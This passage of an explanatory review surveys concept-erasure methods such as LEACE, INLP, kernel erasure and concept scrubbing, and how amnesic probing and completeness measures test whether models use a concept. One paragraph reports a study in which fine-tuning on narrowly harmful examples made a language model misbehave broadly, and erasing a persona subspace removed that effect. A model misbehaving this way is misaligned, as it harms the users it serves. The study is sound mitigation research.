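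TC-LEACE deletes the directions in which images with and without a tube differ within each diagnosis. In the unedited vectors, these directions are c₀ and c₁. In the surgeon and nurse example, it would delete the gender coordinate and keep the profession coordinate. Fitting it requires labels for both the task and the concept, but it can then edit unlabelled vectors. On the X-rays, it recovered about three-quarters of the performance the linear classifier had lost, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE.

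In exchange, TC-LEACE gives up ordinary linear guardedness. The edited vectors still predict the diagnosis and the diagnosis predicts the tube, so a linear probe can again predict the tube better than a constant guess. The guarantee within each diagnosis also depends on having enough examples. Only about 100 images in the fitting data had a tube but no collapsed lung, and in that group the linear probe did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. On CelebA, where most pairs of labels are weakly associated, the overall improvement in task performance across the 85 pairs failed the team's preset significance test. The improvement appeared mainly in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

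### What stronger erasers guarantee

One response to nonlinear probes is to make the eraser nonlinear too. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied RLACE's game to a longer list of features computed from each vector, such as products of its coordinates. A function called a kernel determines which features are on the list. After the erasure, they trained a network to turn the modified features back into an ordinary vector.

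On GloVe embeddings, kernel-based erasure reduced the accuracy with which classifiers using the same kernel predicted gender from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. The reduction did not carry over to other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, changing the settings of the classifier's kernel was enough to raise accuracy from 59% to 98%. A small neural network reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

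QLEACE comes with a proof instead, but only for a limited class of probes. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends LEACE's theorem from weighted sums to polynomials. If the groups have the same averages for all products of up to N coordinates, no polynomial of degree N has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. QLEACE achieves this for N = 2 by giving every group the same mean and covariance. The six biographies already meet that condition, since both groups have mean 0 and variance 2, so QLEACE would leave them unchanged and the cubic rule would still identify everyone's gender.

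QLEACE also needs the true label of every vector it edits, because it transforms each class differently. These transformations can leave traces of the label. Quirke and Belrose used QLEACE to edit CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained image classifiers on the result. After about 16 passes through the data, the loss of some modern classifiers dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited photographs. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and advise caution with quadratic erasers.

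Simpler edits that use the label can also make a concept easier to detect. On the chest X-rays, Haijun He and colleagues subtracted the overall mean difference between images with and without a tube. That difference includes the part due to the diagnosis, so the edit overcorrects within each diagnosis. It raised a neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited vectors, depending on the image network.

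Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, apply the same edit to every vector. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' entire distributions match, not just their means. It measures the mismatch by maximum mean discrepancy, which with their kernel is zero only if the distributions are identical. The experimenter decides how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer hides the concept better but loses more of the other information in the vectors.

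The search doesn't force the means to be exactly equal, so one version of LEOPARD applies a LEACE projection first, which gives it LEACE's linear guarantee on the fitting data. It has no such guarantee against nonlinear probes, only test results, though Saillenfest and Lemberger report that it does better than earlier methods on standard text datasets. Using a projection also limits what LEOPARD can keep. For the six biographies, the only projection that hides gender maps all six to zero.

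A nonlinear map can do better. Replacing x with its absolute value puts both the women and the men at 1, 1 and 2. This keeps the difference between the 1s and the 2s, but no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can then tell the groups apart.

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) work out how much information such a map can keep. They assume finitely many possible vectors, none of which occurs in more than one group. After perfect erasure, the result can carry at most H(X|Z) bits about the original vector X, which is the information in X that remains unknown to someone who knows the concept Z. Under their assumptions, this equals the vector's total information minus the concept's, so erasing gender need not remove more than one bit.

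Their method reaches this limit when one group's probabilities are a rearrangement of the other's. The absolute value works because each group has one position with probability two-thirds and another with probability one-third. For groups that don't match in this way, perfect erasure is still possible but keeps less information. Finding the best map then involves an NP-hard problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

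An eraser can also keep information without keeping it usable. If all the vectors are equally common, any one-to-one pairing of women's vectors with men's reaches the limit, even one that sends a female surgeon and a male nurse to the same point. With real embeddings, the experimenter also has to estimate the distributions from a sample. *LEACE* conjectured in 2023 that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general, and a perfect eraser for finite, known distributions does not refute that.

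Newer methods still aim for full independence between the edited vectors and the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* lists two besides LEOPARD: Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti introduced in 2025, and an encoder-decoder method that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham published in October 2026. Even if these methods succeeded completely, conditional leakage would remain. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the concept are associated, anyone who knows the task label can learn something about the concept from vectors that are independent of it but still carry information about the task. Conditional leakage can also occur without any association. For example, a vector that records only whether two fair coin flips match is independent of each flip, but anyone who knows one flip can work out the other from the vector.

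## If erasing a concept harms performance, was the model using that concept?

Amnesic probing can only show that a network used a concept if the erasure removed nothing else the network relies on. Kumar and colleagues argue that erasers built on probes tend to fail to meet this condition when the concept and the main task are correlated, because the probe picks up features of the task along with those of the concept.

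### Why a probe leans on the wrong feature

A probe will obviously use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can happen even when there is no accuracy to gain. Their assumptions make the probe's job as easy as possible:

- The representation is frozen and splits cleanly into coordinates that depend on the concept and coordinates that serve the main task.
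- The concept's own coordinates are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept perfectly.
- The probe is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. On data that a linear boundary can separate, logistic probes also approach this classifier if they train for long enough.

The best probe that uses only the concept's coordinates has a few examples nearest its boundary. If a linear rule on the main-task coordinates would also get the concept right for those examples, the maximum-margin probe gives the main-task coordinates some weight. Tilting the boundary slightly moves the nearest examples further from it, and the other examples are far enough away that the tilt doesn't bring them as close as the nearest ones were.

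The following illustrative calculation is not from their paper. Each person has a profession coordinate m, positive for surgeons, and a gender coordinate g, positive for men. A clean classifier, meaning one known not to use gender, predicts "surgeon" when m is positive.

| | (m, g) | m after one INLP step | m after LEACE, equal groups | m after LEACE, unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, surgeon | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
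| Woman, nurse | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Man, nurse | (−1, 3) | −2 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Woman, surgeon | (1, −3) | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

A probe that uses only g predicts gender perfectly, with its nearest examples 1 away from the boundary. A probe along (1, 1) is also perfect and has a wider margin, with its nearest examples √2 away. INLP deletes the (1, 1) direction, which changes the profession coordinate to (m − g)/2. This is zero for both male surgeons and female nurses, so the clean classifier can't tell them apart. A second round deletes the only remaining direction and maps every example to (0, 0).

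Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that INLP's first step either mixes concept and task coordinates or, if the probe used only task coordinates, damages the task information and leaves the concept untouched. Later steps can't repair this, and each one shrinks the vectors further.

They find a different problem with adversarial training. Suppose the ideal network passes on a score that depends only on profession. Adding a small gender component to this score can widen the margin on the main task without changing the sign of anyone's score. A probe that predicts gender from the sign is as accurate as before, so the adversary's accuracy can't distinguish the network that uses gender from the one that doesn't.

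### Erasing concepts from classifiers that don't use them

To test INLP, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that couldn't have learned to use the concept, by training them only on examples with a single value of it. A correct erasure should leave such a classifier unchanged. There were four tasks:

- **MultiNLI:** does one sentence contradict another? The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never".
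- **Two Twitter datasets:** does a tweet mention another user, with the author's gender as the concept, and is its sentiment positive, with race as the concept?
- **Synthetic text:** does a sentence contain a number word? The concept was the sentence's length.

They kept the classifiers frozen and varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data used for the erasure, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On the Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it eventually fell to chance at every level, and faster when the correlation was stronger. Anyone running amnesic probing on these classifiers would have seen large drops in accuracy and might have concluded that the classifiers used negation, gender or race.

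Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic text, the experimenters could change a sentence's length directly. When the labels agreed 80% of the time and INLP was stopped as accuracy began to fall, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

For real text, where such direct changes are harder, they propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority groups, in which the usual correlation breaks, such as female surgeons and male nurses:

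ψ = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority groups) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

A classifier that gets 60% of these examples right, where a clean one gets 80%, scores 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score correlated at 0.83 or more with the effect of changing the concept directly. But a classifier that only guesses would also score above zero without using the concept, so a high score alone doesn't show that a classifier relies on it.

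By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the concept in the Twitter tasks, and on the synthetic text it produced some reliance on sentence length where ordinary training had produced none. Adversarial training also made an initially clean classifier use the concept.

An appendix covers the case where the concept is absent from the representation. When the concept and main-task labels were uncorrelated, a probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because it was predicting the concept from main-task features. A probe can therefore appear to detect a concept that isn't there, and an eraser that relies on this probe can delete only task information.

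### Do better erasers escape the argument?

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that other methods based on probing classifiers would fail in similar ways, but they didn't test RLACE or LEACE. LEACE doesn't train a probe, so their result about margins doesn't apply to it. In the example, if the four groups are equally common, men and women have the same average profession coordinate, and LEACE leaves m unchanged.

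Erasure can still harm a clean classifier when gender and profession are correlated. Suppose male surgeons and female nurses each make up 40% of the population, and the other two groups 10% each. The covariance direction is now (0.6, 1.4), and LEACE turns the profession coordinate into 0.7m − 0.3g, so the clean classifier's score now depends on gender. With a threshold of zero, it still classifies everyone correctly, though male surgeons' scores are closer to the threshold than before. An equally clean classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would mislabel all the male surgeons, reducing its accuracy from 100% to 60%.

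Any eraser that achieves linear guardedness has to change the clean classifier's scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it covaries with gender because most surgeons are men. Under linear guardedness, no such sum can covary with gender. SPLINCE, which preserves covariance with the task, makes the score about 1.09m − 0.47g, which still contains gender.

One solution is to fit the eraser on a sample where the groups are equally common, then apply it to the real population. This keeps m intact in the example. A linear probe could still predict gender from profession afterwards, but that is reasonable if the aim is to test whether the classifier uses gender itself. This method requires labels for both properties and enough examples of the rare combinations.

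*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a related constraint. If two features lie along unit vectors with cosine ρ, deleting one by orthogonal projection leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ². An oblique projection can keep the other at full length, but it must then stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the features align.

Nonlinear erasers also struggle with correlated concepts. *MANCE* (2026) tests erasers on 40 attributes of face photographs, allowing at most 3 percentage points of harm to other attributes. By the harder of two success criteria, its best method succeeded for 39 attributes when harm was measured on the attributes least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when it was measured on the most correlated ones. An earlier method, Obliviator, succeeded for 15 and 2 respectively.

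### Amnesic probing with LEACE

Even so, replacing INLP greatly changes the results of amnesic probing. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased three grammatical concepts from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The figures in brackets are the results of deleting the same number of random directions instead.

| | Grammatical dependency | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
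|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP's figures for the first two concepts mean little, because the random control did even more harm. Erasing grammatical dependencies with LEACE lowers accuracy by 7 points, while the random control barely changes it. This is much better evidence that BERT uses something in the deleted directions. The size of the effect is less certain, because mean projection, which in principle deletes the same directions and differs only in its range, lowers accuracy by nearly 15 points, about twice as much. The figures also come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results.

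The choice of eraser also affects where in the network a concept seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. However, earlier layers may use it too, and the layers after the edit may be able to rebuild it from nonlinear traces or neighbouring words.

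### What the controls can miss

The random-directions control can't show whether the harm came from erasing the concept or something correlated with it, because random directions barely overlap with either. In the unequal example, the direction that LEACE deletes has a squared cosine of 0.155 with the profession axis. If m and g were two of BERT's 768 coordinates, the squared cosine for a random direction would average 1/768, or about 0.0013. Erasing gender would hurt the clean classifier with a threshold of 0.5, while deleting a random direction would hardly affect it, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier used gender.

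Learned directions also tend to carry more of the data's variance, so deleting a random direction is a much smaller edit. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, compared with averages of 0.05% to 0.26% for random ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects for this by matching the random edits for energy. It also adds 11 checks of whether LEACE's effects on BERT were specific to the erased concept, and eight passed. One failure was uninformative because BERT already got 96.3% of the answers right and the task was too easy to reveal a drop.

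Restoring the true labels doesn't solve the problem either. A classifier retrained on 0.7m − 0.3g and the true gender can work out everyone's profession, so accuracy returns to 100%, which seems to confirm that gender was what the original classifier had lost. Retraining without the gender labels would also restore 100% accuracy, exposing the mistake. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' version of this control, accuracy after LEACE rose to between 96.6% and 96.8%, higher than for unedited BERT, so the retraining must have done more than replace the missing labels.

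Researchers still rely on comparisons with random deletion. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) calls a feature "representation-causal" if a probe can find it and erasing it causes a statistically significant drop in performance that is larger than the drop from a random deletion. None of these conditions tests whether the erasure also damaged correlated features.

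*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples can make it misbehave much more broadly. Deleting a chosen subspace during fine-tuning cut the measured rate of this broader misbehavior from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace left it at 27.5%. The paper acknowledges that deleting the chosen subspace may have removed the model's ability to represent any character, not just a misaligned one.

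### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept after one erasure, an experimenter can erase it again at each layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing:

1. Fit LEACE on the vectors entering the first layer, and edit them.
2. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE eraser on the vectors entering the next layer, edit those, and continue to the end of the network.

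The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited network might miss part of the concept. INLP is unsuitable because its damage accumulates until the network produces gibberish.

Belrose et al. (2023) scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how many bits each model needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. They also tried SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that deletes the directions in which the representation covaries with the concept, but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates or restore the mean.

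| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and say that SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. But random deletion does almost no harm to any of these models, so SAL passes this control as easily as LEACE does. Passing it therefore can't show that LEACE's estimate is accurate.

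The Pythia results are a reason to doubt that harm from erasure shows the model was using the concept. After part of speech was scrubbed with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models, including the smallest (160M), predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only how common each word is. A model could lose part of speech and still match that baseline, so the edits probably damaged other information as well, or produced vectors that the later layers couldn't process normally.

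### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two assumptions behind amnesic probing directly. They train separate validation probes on data in which the target concept and another property are independent, so that neither probe can gain from using the other property. They then run these probes on the edited vectors. For a concept with two values,

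completeness = 1 − 2 × (distance between the concept probe's output and 50/50)

selectivity = 1 − (change in the other probe's output) / (largest possible change)

Completeness and selectivity both use total variation distance, which for a concept with two values is the difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to either value. If the concept probe still assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 after erasure, completeness is 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit has to score high on both to be reliable.

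Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". In the final layer, erasing the subject's number had a completeness of 0.33 with INLP and 0.30 with RLACE, and a selectivity of 0.78 with both. They did not test LEACE. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to switch the number between singular and plural instead of erasing it, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Canby and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that the most serious problems mostly affect erasure, and that switching a concept tests for its use more reliably.

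The erasers' low scores may partly reflect how they were measured. Guardedness doesn't make an existing probe output 50/50 for each input. In the unequal example, LEACE changes the gender coordinate to 0.3g − 0.7m, which is −0.4 for male surgeons and 1.6 for male nurses. Men and women both average zero, but a gender probe that reads only this coordinate would still output something other than 50/50 for every person. Canby and colleagues suggest that their probes may handle erased vectors badly because no real sentence has a subject without a number. Switching the number from singular to plural or back avoids this problem, but with a selectivity of 0.72, it may still have side effects.

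Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, apply the same measures to two other language models, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their method, HDMI, edits a vector without using a probe, moving it in whichever direction most increases the score of the desired verb relative to the original one. On similar sentences with Llama-3-8B, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. They did not test any erasers. HDMI is also less useful for showing what a model relies on. It chooses the edit for its effect on the verb, so a changed verb is not evidence that the model normally uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

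A more direct test compares an estimated effect with a known one. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate CVs and other texts from explicit causal models. They can change a concept such as a candidate's race, let the change affect whatever depends on it, and regenerate the text with everything else fixed. The resulting change in a classifier's output is the effect that an explanation method should recover. They tested several explanation methods, including linear erasure, on five models. Matching, which compares texts with similar representations but different values of the concept, did best overall but still left considerable room for improvement.
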